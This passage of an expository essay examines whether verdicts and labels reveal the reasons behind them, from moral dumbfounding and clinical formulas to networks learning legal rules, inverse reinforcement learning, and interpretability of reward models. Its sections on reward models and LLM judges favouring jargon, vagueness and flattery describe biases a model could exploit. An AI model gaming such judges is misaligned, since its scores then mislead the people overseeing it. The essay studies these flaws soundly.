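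Royzman and colleagues then looked for people who truly had no reason for their judgement. Of 53 students, 14 accepted both that the siblings would come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still said that the act was not OK. When an interviewer went through the inconsistency with them, one changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of the original 53.

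McHugh, McGann and colleagues observe in *Reasons or rationalizations* that the interviewer who pointed out those inconsistencies was also applying social pressure. Their main objection is that someone may agree with a reason on a questionnaire without having judged by it. They therefore counted a reason as a possible basis for the verdict only if people both mentioned it unprompted and endorsed it. In a second study, they also required people to apply harm-based reasons consistently to other cases. They still found dumbfounding under these rules, but it is less common than the original 68% suggests. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), 17% of people admitted they had no reasons in interviews, and 16% to 20% did so in later computer tasks. Including people who wrote only something like "it's just wrong" raised the rates in the later tasks to between 24% and 32%.

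Stanley and colleagues came closer to testing whether a reason affects people's judgements. They asked 238 people about a version of the story with first cousins, and the more likely people thought it was that harm could have resulted, the more wrong they judged the act (a correlation of 0.64). The correlation alone doesn't show that the perceived risk influenced the judgements, because people who condemn an act may then imagine harms. But in a further experiment, drawing attention to harms that could have occurred made people's verdicts more severe, so the risk of harm must influence some of them. That risk is a legitimate reason to condemn an act even if nothing bad happens, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

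People therefore make up their reasons afterwards for some moral verdicts but not for others. A rationale by itself rarely shows whether it was made up afterwards, and the same difficulty arises with the rationales that language models write.

### Formulas that outdo their judges

Other psychologists ignored what judges say and tried to predict their verdicts. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Paul Hoffman (1960) described formulas that approximate a clinician's verdicts by adding up a few weighted facts about each case. He called them "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different structures. Similarly, a formula may match a clinician's verdicts without copying the thinking that led to them.

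Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, found that such a formula could even be more accurate than the clinician. Twenty-nine clinicians had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's verdicts, without using the correct diagnoses. The clinicians' verdicts had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas.

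It sounds impossible for a copy to beat the original, but the arithmetic is simple. Let J be the clinician's score for a patient, M the formula's score, and E whatever is left over, so that J = M + E. The usual fitting method makes M and E uncorrelated. If E comes from tiredness or mood, it has nothing to do with the diagnosis Y either. J and M then have the same covariance with Y, but J is more spread out because it includes E. Correlation divides covariance by spread, so

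correlation(J, Y) = R × correlation(M, Y)

where R is the correlation between the clinician and the formula. If R is 0.8 and the formula's accuracy is 0.40, the clinician's is only 0.32. The formula wins because it applies her policy without her bad days. It can lose if E contains real information, like the information that Alur and colleagues detected in emergency doctors' decisions.

Even if the formula left out mostly noise, its accuracy doesn't show that it captured how people weighed their reasons. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) reported that an admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at 0.19 with the ratings that teaching staff later gave the same students. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25. Dawes then tried formulas with random weights, keeping only the direction of each weight right, so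 that better grades always helped an applicant. These averaged 0.39, even though the sizes of their weights were not based on the committee's judgements.

Every successful formula used a sensible choice of facts and counted each in the right direction. Somebody had to know that good grades count in favour of an applicant, which is knowledge of a normative reason. People supplied that knowledge when they chose the inputs, before anyone fitted a formula to verdicts.

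### Who looks trustworthy?

People deliberate much less over a first impression of a face than over a diagnosis. In *Deep Models of Superficial Face Judgments*, Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2022) collected over a million ratings of about a thousand computer-generated faces on 34 attributes, including how trustworthy each face looked. They trained a model to predict the average ratings from the numbers that an image generator uses to draw a face. The model could then alter a face to make it look more or less trustworthy to people.

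The faces belonged to no real people, so the raters' judgements of trustworthiness could not be right or wrong. The model was meant to predict those impressions, which Peterson and colleagues warn need not match what anyone is really like. Nicholas Rule and colleagues (2013) compared impressions of real faces with people's conduct in *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*. Raters judged executives who had committed crimes to be no less trustworthy than other executives. Ratings of students' faces also did not predict which students would cheat on a test.

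Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that an impression is correct. They may all be reacting to the same turned-down mouth, which would explain their verdict without justifying it. The argument that there is little to lose looks strongest here, because a label that omits the mouth has not omitted a good reason. But recording a bad reason is still useful, because it shows that the verdict is worth little. Someone who finds "untrustworthy" in a dataset might take it for a finding about a person's conduct, but she would know to ignore it if it came with the note "his mouth turns down".

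### Knowing more than one can tell

The opening argument also assumes that intuitive judgements are made without reasons. The philosopher Michael Polanyi denied this. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he argued that we can know more than we can tell, as when we recognise a face among thousands but can't say how. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus applied a similar idea to skill. Beginners follow rules, but experts see a situation as similar to others they have met and respond without rules. Experts who have to state their rules tend to fall back on those they learned as beginners.

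In *Sources of Power*, the psychologist Gary Klein (1998) describes a fire lieutenant who was with his crew, spraying water on what looked like a simple kitchen fire, when he felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement, which he didn't know existed. He first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but when Klein questioned him, he learned that the room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire and too quiet for such a hot one. These were excellent reasons to leave, and they seem to have influenced the lieutenant even though he didn't initially give them. Klein's account is a reconstruction made after the event, so it illustrates tacit expertise better than it proves it.

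*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) treats this gap between performance and explanation as a normal feature of expertise. It cites studies by Bilalić and colleagues, which found that experts' attention often diverges from the reasoning they report. Oh argues that we accept experts anyway because their verdicts have proved reliable, though philosophers dispute when reliability is enough. In the lieutenant's case, a label such as "evacuate" would have omitted the heat and the quiet that guided his judgement, and a box for his rationale wouldn't have captured them either.

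Past reasoning can also shape a judgement made much later. Peter Railton (2014), in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*, argues that intuitions come from a learning system that experience keeps adjusting. Suppose an examiner spent her first years arguing with colleagues about whether essays answered the question. She now dislikes an evasive essay within a page, without repeating those arguments. If she then says that it dodges the question, she may be composing that explanation on the spot, but the reason it gives helped to form her reaction. Railton's account doesn't justify every intuition, because some, such as the bias towards the stockings on the right, don't come from earlier reasoning.

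### Reasons for other people

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber accept that people often find reasons after they have made up their minds. They expect this because they think reasoning evolved mainly for dealing with others. People produce reasons to justify themselves and persuade others, and they examine other people's reasons to decide whether to be persuaded. People tend to be lazy when producing reasons and much more demanding when someone else offers them.

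Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, with a version of the choice-blindness trick. People solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. The researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from another participant. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong. So people who had accepted a bad argument of their own could see what was wrong with it once they thought it was someone else's.

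The argument that there is little to lose fails even if its psychology is right, because a reason that didn't cause a judgement may still justify it. Suppose a teacher fails an essay because the handwriting annoys him, then looks for something to write in the margin. He writes that the conclusion contradicts the second paragraph. The remark doesn't explain why he failed the essay, but if the contradiction is there, it may well justify the fail. The student can also check the remark, and reply that the second paragraph describes a view she goes on to reject. If she gets back only the word "fail", she has nothing to reply to. Anyone who later uses the mark as a label can't tell whether it was justified without marking the essay again.

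The teacher's remark in the margin is still a poor guide to what produced the mark. A colleague who reads it may conclude that he marks fairly, when he has been failing students for untidy handwriting all year. Asking him may not reveal this, because he may sincerely deny that handwriting affected his marks. She would need to compare the marks he gives the same essays in neat and untidy handwriting.

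## Can a model recover the reasons from verdicts alone?

The teacher's colleague can test him with neat and untidy copies of the same essay, but a model trained on his marks has only the essays he received. If every untidy essay was also badly argued, the model could predict his marks equally well from the handwriting or from the arguments. It is easy to check which one the model uses, but nobody knows for certain which one the teacher used, so there is nothing to compare the model with.

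Researchers have avoided this problem by writing the rules themselves. They use the rules to produce verdicts, train a model on the verdicts alone, then test whether it has learned the rules.

### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Neural networks were fashionable at the time, and their supporters hoped that a network could learn a vague legal concept from past cases without anyone having to analyse the law. Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

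1. The applicant is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is married to the patient.
4. The applicant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

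The last condition is deliberately awkward, because an observer who knows only the distance, or only the type of patient, can infer nothing about whether the applicant meets it.

A computer program made up the applicants and applied the rules to them. Twelve inputs mattered: age, sex, five yearly contributions, marriage, absence, capital, type of patient and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant random numbers to see whether they would impair the networks' performance. He trained the networks on 2,400 applicants, half of them eligible. The reason for each refusal was the condition the applicant had failed, but the label recorded only the refusal.

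The networks were right about 99% of the time on 2,000 new applicants. Bench-Capon then made up applicants aged 0 to 100 who met every condition except, in some cases, the one about age. The networks with one or two hidden layers (layers of units between the inputs and the output) classified nearly all of them as eligible for the pensioners' benefit, including young children. The verdicts of a network with three hidden layers depended partly on age and sex, but its qualifying ages for men and women differed by fifteen years instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. The distance condition had no effect on any of the networks' verdicts.

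### More cases, or better ones

Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), with modern software and up to 50,000 training cases. Like Bench-Capon, they used two kinds of training set. In an ordinary set, the program makes each refused applicant fail one chosen condition and fills in everything else at random, so most fail several. In a single-failure set, each refused applicant fails exactly one of the six conditions.

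The table gives the accuracy of their networks with one hidden layer, averaged over 50 runs. In the last two columns, every test applicant meets all the conditions except possibly the one named.

| Training cases | Ordinary tests | Single-failure tests | Only age and sex decide | Only patient type and distance decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
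| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

Half of the applicants in the last column are eligible, so an accuracy of 50.05% is about what random guessing would achieve. The network got this score by accepting almost every applicant. A reader who saw only the first column would have no reason to suspect this. They would also choose the wrong network from the two trained on 50,000 cases, because the one that scored slightly higher on ordinary tests had learned the rules much less well.

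Choosing better training cases helped more than adding more of them. The network trained on 2,400 single-failure cases did far better on the distance condition than the one trained on 50,000 ordinary cases.

### How to score 99% with four conditions

Refused applicants in the ordinary sets failed 4.1 conditions on average, so a network could usually refuse them correctly without having learned every condition. Bench-Capon worked through an example with 2,400 cases. The program had produced the 1,200 refused applicants in six groups of 200, each made to fail a different condition. A network that has learned four of the conditions will correctly refuse the 800 applicants in those four groups. The other 400 were made to fail one of the remaining two conditions, but they may also fail some of the four the network has learned. If the chance of failing each of those is a half, only 1 in 16 applicants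 meets all four, so the network wrongly accepts 25 of the 400. It classifies everyone else correctly, for a score of 98.95%.

The assumption of a half is cautious. An applicant whose contributions are random has only a 6 in 32 chance of having paid at least four of the five, and only about 3 in 10 applicants have little enough capital to qualify. With those chances, a network that ignored age and distance would wrongly accept about six applicants out of 2,400 and score 99.8%, the same score as the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases.

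The same probabilities explain why the distance condition was so hard to learn. A refusal shows the effect of distance most clearly when the applicant meets the other five conditions, because only distance can then explain the refusal. About one in 190 random applicants meets all five. So of the 200 applicants in a small ordinary set who were meant to fail on distance, about one failed on distance alone. The set of 50,000 had about 22 such applicants, compared with 200 in the small single-failure set.

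The networks were capable of learning the distance condition. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit's conditions to age and distance and removed the irrelevant numbers, networks trained on ordinary cases scored about 98% on the distance test.

How worrying this is depends on which kind of training set real cases resemble. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, treats the ordinary sets as more realistic because nobody controls how real cases fail. Bench-Capon leaned the other way, arguing that people tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so real refusals would often fail on only one or two conditions. This seems right for a benefits office, where few applicants are unmarried children. But he added that it assumes claimants know roughly what the conditions are, and that someone who doesn't know the conditions can't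 tell which kind of data she has. The researchers had to know all six conditions to build the single-failure sets.

Listing the inputs that a network relies on doesn't show whether it has learned the reasons behind the verdicts either. Steging and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME, two standard tools that estimate how much each input contributes to an output. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP gave distance no more weight than the irrelevant numbers and left patient type out of the top twenty inputs, which was good reason to doubt that the network had learned the rule. For the network trained on 50,000, SHAP ranked both inputs highly. That network did use them, but it combined them wrongly and scored 64.44% on cases that those two inputs alone decided. A reader who saw the right inputs at the top of the SHAP chart could easily have concluded that the network had learned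 the rule.

### When can a person be blamed?

The invented benefit, with its odd rule about distance, might have been an unfair test, so Steging and colleagues also tried real law. They used the two articles of the Dutch civil code that set out when someone must pay for damage he has caused. Among other things, the act must be unlawful and imputable to him. An act is imputable if it was his fault, or if the law or common opinion makes him answerable for its cause.

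The researchers reduced the articles to ten yes-or-no facts, which can combine in 1,024 ways. The person has to pay in 112 of these. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, enough to include practically every combination, were perfect or almost perfect, but the researchers note that a lookup table would have done as well. They then trained networks on 500 cases that covered about 35% of the combinations, and these networks still gave the right answer for 97% to 98% of all 1,024.

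To test imputability, the researchers used the 128 combinations in which every other requirement for payment was met. The act is imputable in 112 of them, so a network could score 87.5% by always predicting payment. The networks trained on 500 cases scored between 91% and 94%, only 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points higher.

The preprint also reports that the network with three hidden layers wrongly imposed payment in 87.5% of the non-imputable cases, and that its accuracy was 91.45%. These figures can't both be right, because getting 14 of the 16 cases wrong would have limited its accuracy to 89.1%. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeat both figures in the published conference paper of the same title. The accuracies are probably more reliable, because the outputs reported for a second condition, unlawfulness, don't fit the network's accuracy either. If the networks made all their mistakes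 on the non-imputable cases, as the paper indicates, the accuracies imply that they still got between 45% and 70% of those cases wrong.

The cause is much the same as before. An act is non-imputable only when all three grounds for blame are missing, which is one combination in eight. In the small training set, nobody had to pay in about 250 cases, and non-imputability would have been the sole reason in only about four of them on average.

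### Many rules fit the same verdicts

The general point is a matter of counting. Suppose that a network has seen 362 of the 1,024 combinations, about 35%. A rule that fits those verdicts may give either answer for each of the remaining 662, so the number of rules that fit is

2⁶⁶² ≈ 10¹⁹⁹.

All of these rules agree with every verdict the network has seen. One is the Dutch civil code, and another requires payment in exactly those unseen cases where the code doesn't. The verdicts give no grounds for choosing between the two. Still, the networks ended up close to the code, which they could hardly have done by luck. Every learning method has what computer scientists call an inductive bias, which leads it to choose some rules over others that fit the training cases equally well, often because they are smoother or simpler.

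Different methods can learn different wrong rules from the same source. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* collects later attempts to learn the rules of Bench-Capon's benefit. A program called HeRo, which searches for rules with exceptions, reportedly reached high accuracy with a theory that left out contributions, whereas the earlier networks had missed age and distance. HeRo's theory also awarded the benefit to everyone unless there was a ground for refusal, while the original rule requires an applicant to satisfy six conditions. The two approaches may lead to the same verdicts, but they would give a refused applicant a different idea of what she had to prove.

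A third method did better because it was given some reasons. Martin Možina and colleagues had an expert explain why the program had got particular cases wrong. After six explanations, the program's rules were almost exactly right, with only a distance slightly inaccurate. Researchers have since found that language models can also generalise differently from identical data if they have first learned different reasons for it.

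### What no amount of behaviour can settle

The right additional cases would have solved the problem in these experiments, because only one rule fits the verdicts on all 1,024 combinations. But even a complete record of a person's behaviour isn't enough to determine what she wants.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked how a program could infer an agent's goals by watching what it does. They described the goals by a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and assumed that the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. They noticed that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action is then worse than any other. Many less trivial rewards usually fit as well. The behaviour alone could not determine which reward was right, so Ng and Russell added a sensible preference of their own for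 small rewards that made the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) took the argument further in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. People don't always act in their own interest, so an observer has to work out both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. Write R for her reward function and p for her planner, meaning whatever turns her wants into actions. Her behaviour π is then

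π = p(R).

The observer sees π and has to split it into p and R. Take a lender who refuses everyone with missed payments. The obvious account is that she wants her loans repaid and is good at judging who will repay. But her decisions also fit a lender who wants her loans to fail and is so bad at arranging it that she always does the opposite of what would help. Or she may want nothing at all, and refuse these people out of pure habit. Let −p be the planner that does for any reward what p would do for the opposite reward, and let h be the habit, which produces π regardless of the reward. Then

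p(R) = (−p)(−R) = h(0) = π.

All three accounts predict the same decision for every application anyone could send her, so further applications won't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity doesn't give a scientist a reason to prefer the obvious account. The account based on habit needs little more than a description of what she does, since it adds only a reward of zero, so it is about as simple as any account can be. A true account of a human being, which describes her wants and her particular mistakes separately, is likely to be more complicated. They concluded that an observer needs some assumptions about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone can't supply them.

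People make such assumptions about each other all the time, for example that a lender doesn't want bad debts. The result doesn't rule out inferring people's preferences from their decisions, but it means that doing so requires some prior knowledge of human beings.

The reasons behind a rule raise the same difficulty. A network trained on enough prescriptions could learn MYCIN's age limit for tetracycline perfectly without learning anything about teeth. Even complete success on Bench-Capon's benefit would have amounted to learning six conditions, without learning why out-patients have to live so far away. (In this case there was no reason, except that he wanted a difficult condition.)

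### A taste for jargon

Reward models learn from far messier verdicts than these, and nobody can write down the rules behind those verdicts. Researchers can still vary one quality of an answer at a time, much as Bench-Capon varied age. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, increasing one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. To add jargon, for example, the model turned the claim that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each quality, they took 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that quality, had three people compare the answers in each pair, and recorded the majority's choice.

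They then compared these choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, and three commercial language models acting as judges. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of the pairs. Across the five qualities, more of a quality correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and moderately positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

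The reward models clearly favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did, and on these qualities they disagreed with the majority more than half the time. Both the reward models and people favoured lists, and the disagreement there was only about 15%. Surprisingly, the reward models favoured flattery slightly less often than people did. The commercial judges, however, chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

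The reward models' preference for jargon might have come from their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had picked that answer 54.4% of the time. This is a weak tendency, and it doesn't show that they liked jargon. Perhaps people who know a subject use its vocabulary, and the annotators were choosing the better-informed answer. Either reason would produce the same label and the same gradient. When the researchers separated jargon from everything that normally comes with it, people mostly didn't want it, but the reward models still favored it.

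That history is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The reward models started out as general language models and could already have had some of these preferences. The human sample is also fairly small, and a language model that rewrites an answer to be vague may make it worse in other ways too. The reward models' outputs show which qualities they favour but not how they compute their scores, so other researchers have looked for features representing such qualities in the internal activity of reward models.

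Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried a remedy that closely resembles the single-failure training set. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted quality, added it to the answer that annotators had rejected, and trained the reward models further on the result. In the new pairs, answers full of jargon repeatedly lost to plain ones. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But for lists and flattery, where the models had not overvalued these qualities before, disagreement rose by about four or five points. The remedy penalized whatever quality the researchers chose, so they needed to know beforehand which ones people disliked.

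### What the judges saw in the photographs

A model can sometimes find an influence on verdicts that nobody had thought to look for. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how judges in an American county decided whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained a model to predict these decisions using only the defendants' mug shots. They estimated that the mug shot alone accounted for up to half of what was predictable about the decisions.

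The model predicted the chance of detention for each face, but its output didn't show which features the prediction depended on. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked the obvious candidates, such as race, age and the impressions psychologists usually ask about, like trustworthiness and attractiveness. These explained only part of the predictions. So the researchers used a second model, which generates artificial faces, to alter a face gradually until its predicted chance of detention went up or down. They showed people the two versions and asked what was different.

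People said that one of the faces looked better groomed. The researchers then controlled for grooming and repeated the procedure, and this time people said that one face looked fuller or heavier. In the real cases, judges had been less likely to detain defendants who were well groomed or had heavy faces. Neither influence had appeared in earlier research.

This is a success for learning from verdicts. No judge is likely to have written "well shaven" in the file, and if the psychologists are right about how people explain themselves, many would have sincerely denied that it mattered. Asking judges to record their reasons would have missed an influence that could be recovered from their decisions. However, people still had to name that influence by looking at the altered faces, so they could only find what they were able to see and describe.

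It is also unclear what the judges were reacting to. A judge sees more than a photograph, and an unkempt defendant may also have been drunk or homeless, either of which could have come up at the hearing. At most, grooming and a heavy face are causes of the verdicts, which doesn't show that the verdicts were correct. Judges are supposed to consider whether a defendant will return for trial and whether he is a danger to others. A model trained to predict judges' decisions, without regard to what released defendants went on to do, cannot show whether grooming is related to either.

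## What do the features inside a trained model show about its reasons?

Bharadwaj and colleagues edited answers and found that jargon raised reward models' scores, and Ludwig and Mullainathan discovered the effect of grooming by altering faces. Neither method required looking inside the model. But a neural network, unlike a judge, can be inspected completely. A researcher can record every number that its units pass to one another, change any of them, and see what happens to the output. However, most of these numbers mean as little on their own as the 13,483 that Lucie pointed at in SmartCredit.

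### Finding a feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model represents the accuracy of the answers it scores. She could train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input. She collects 1,000 answers, marks each one accurate or inaccurate, runs them through the model, and records the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, h. The probe computes

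w · h + b,

which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the result is positive for accurate answers and negative for inaccurate ones. If the probe then sorts new answers correctly, the activity carries information about accuracy.

The reward model may still not use that information. Perhaps the accurate answers in her sample tend to cite sources, and the probe detects citations rather than accuracy. Or the activity may carry information about accuracy that never affects the score. To find out, she has to change the activity so that the probe's result switches to "inaccurate", leave everything else alone, and see whether the score falls.

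Kenneth Li and colleagues took both steps with a network they had trained to play Othello. According to the philosopher Chalmers (2025) in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, their probe could detect from the network's activity whether there was a black tile on square e4. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network's moves became better suited to a board with a white tile there. Chalmers connects probes with the idea that a state represents whatever it carries information about, and interventions with the idea that what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it drives. Philosophers increasingly think that a full theory of representation needs both ideas.

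A successful intervention on a model can change less than it seems to. Chalmers discusses an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who located activity that led a language model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edited the model so that it wrote "Rome". The edited model also wrote that people who wanted to see the tower should fly to Rome, so the edit affected more than that one completion. But when other researchers gave a model edited this way the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower, which shows that the edit had changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower stands.

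A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders don't need a list of candidates. They also deal with the problem that a layer of a neural network seems to hold more features than it has units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual hypothesis, which is that each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity, and a layer has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. On this hypothesis, a single unit takes part in several unrelated features.

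A sparse autoencoder takes the activity x at some layer, rewrites it as a much longer list z, sets all but the k largest entries of z to zero, and rebuilds x as closely as it can from the rest:

z = TopK[W₁(x − b)]

x̂ = W₂z + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b is a list of constants. Training adjusts all three to reduce the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. Because only a few entries of z can be active at once, each tends to come to represent something that recurs across many texts. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made z sixteen times as long as x. For a model with 4,096 numbers at each layer, this gives 65,536 possible features, at most 192 of them active at once.

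The entries come without names, so a second language model usually reads the texts that activate an entry most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. Williams and colleagues warn that researchers use "feature" both for the pattern inside the model and for the property in the world that it stands for. The description can be wrong about which property the pattern stands for.

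### A score taken apart

Suppose all this has gone well, and two features, accuracy and length, completely determine a toy reward model's scores. The model multiplies accuracy by 1.0 and length by 0.6. Answer A is accurate and short, and answer B is inaccurate and long.

| | Accuracy × 1.0 | Length × 0.6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Answer B | 0 × 1.0 = 0 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 1.8 |

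B wins by 0.2 because it scores 1.2 higher than A on length and 1.0 lower on accuracy. A would have won if the weight on length had been below 0.5.

As an explanation this is hard to improve on, since it gives the cause, its size, and the change that would have reversed the result. But it shows only that length decided the result, not whether length should count. A user who asked for every exception to a tax rule may well want a longer answer, and one who asked for the date doesn't. The arithmetic is the same for both. (Philosophers dispute whether a fuller account of the model could ever justify the score as well.)

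### What the descriptions say, and how researchers check them

Zhang and colleagues built a full-sized reward model on this plan, called SARM. Its score is a weighted sum of the features from a sparse autoencoder:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

They first trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary web text. Then they trained the weights on human preference data with the same loss as a normal reward model. They had the language model GPT-4o describe the features. One feature with a positive weight responded to calculations and programming, and another to ethical matters such as privacy and respect.

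These are topics more than reasons. A calculation hardly counts in an answer's favour unless the question calls for one. Training may have given the feature its weight because people preferred answers that showed their working, but the description doesn't show whether this happened. To test the descriptions, Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety-related features. This changed scores substantially on a set of safety questions but hardly at all on the original data. Changing a feature's weight was bound to affect scores wherever the feature was active, so the test shows only that these features are active mainly where safety is the topic.

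A sparse autoencoder also learns its features before anyone trains it on preferences. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that the features may therefore have nothing to do with what people prefer. To select relevant ones, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, keep the 128 features most over-represented in preferred answers and the 128 most over-represented in rejected ones. This ensures that the features correlate with people's verdicts, as jargon did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, but people may still have judged on other grounds.

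In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to the preference data instead of a reward model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two answers in each comparison. The autoencoder had only 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. For each feature, they gave a language model five pairs on which it was strongly active, and the model generated a description of the difference, such as "uses emojis".

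The researchers tested each description by giving it to another language model with 300 new pairs of answers and asking which answer in each pair had more of the quality described. They kept a description only if these judgements correlated with the feature's activity more than chance would explain. Some of the remaining features were strongly associated with people's choices. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request was associated with a win rate 31 percentage points lower, after adjusting for length.

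Annotators for one of the datasets sometimes wrote down why they chose an answer. The autoencoder never received these rationales, yet a language model classified 60.4% of them as matching at least one of the features active for the pair. With four inactive features picked at random, the figure was 33.3%. Since a third of the rationales match by chance, only the 27-point gap counts as evidence. It suggests that the differences people cite can often be detected in the data even if nobody records the rationale. Movva and colleagues don't claim that the features caused the choices, and they acknowledge Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about such rationales.

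The method would probably also miss whether an answer is correct, which is often the best reason to prefer it. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method also can't find a preference about something that never varies. If both answers in every pair have a secular outlook, the choices can't show whether annotators would have preferred a traditional one, much as Bench-Capon's ordinary cases rarely showed the effect of distance.

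Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, start from possible reasons instead. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, people assume she chose it for its small classes rather than its place in the alphabet. A standard preference model treats both as equally plausible causes. So Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, and condense these into ten or fifteen dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. They then found the direction in an embedding that best matched each dimension. The language model supplies the kind of prior assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann considered necessary.

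Wojtowicz and colleagues checked their results with participants in two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and the other with 449 choosing films. Participants saw statements of what the model had inferred from their choices and could correct them. Restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of choices it had not seen, and participants' corrections improved them further. Participants also preferred the profiles that the method gave them. This preference is weaker evidence than the improved predictions, because people will accept a plausible but wrong account of themselves, while a wrong account should not improve predictions. The dimensions are still a coarse summary, covering 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, and only 6% for chatbots' answers.

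The hardest test comes from He, Wu and colleagues' *RewardExplainer* (2026). They trained a language model to read two answers that a reward model had scored and describe specific behaviours that might explain the gap. They then tested the descriptions by rewriting the answers. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. Both happened for only 38% to 48% of the descriptions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, which had no special training in the task.

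The rewriting may have caused some of these failures, because it is hard to remove a worked example from an answer without damaging the rest. Still, more than half of the descriptions failed a test that a true and complete account should pass, and a reader would have had little reason to doubt them. He and colleagues never looked inside the reward model, so their method could equally well test descriptions that came from inside it.

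### Is a feature even the right kind of thing?

Even if every description is accurate, a more basic objection is that a single feature can at most represent a fact, while a reason is a relation in which a fact supports a verdict. The fact that a patient's breathing rate has doubled can be a reason to conclude that he is deteriorating, but it may hardly count if he has just climbed the stairs. A complete catalogue of a model's features would therefore list facts without showing what any of them was a reason for.

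Chalmers's work suggests that a feature may represent only a concept, not a full statement. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing which statement the model represents isn't enough either, because a lending model might represent that a certain group is often denied loans as a fact about the world, or it might have this as a goal.

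However, a model also has weights, which connect its features to its verdict. In the toy example, the relation between length and the verdict is in the weight, 0.6. This relation is crude, because the same 0.6 applies whether the user wants a tax guide or the date. Wang and colleagues studied reward models whose weights can vary with the question. Several small scorers, called experts, each score the answer, and a router uses the question to set how much each expert's score counts.

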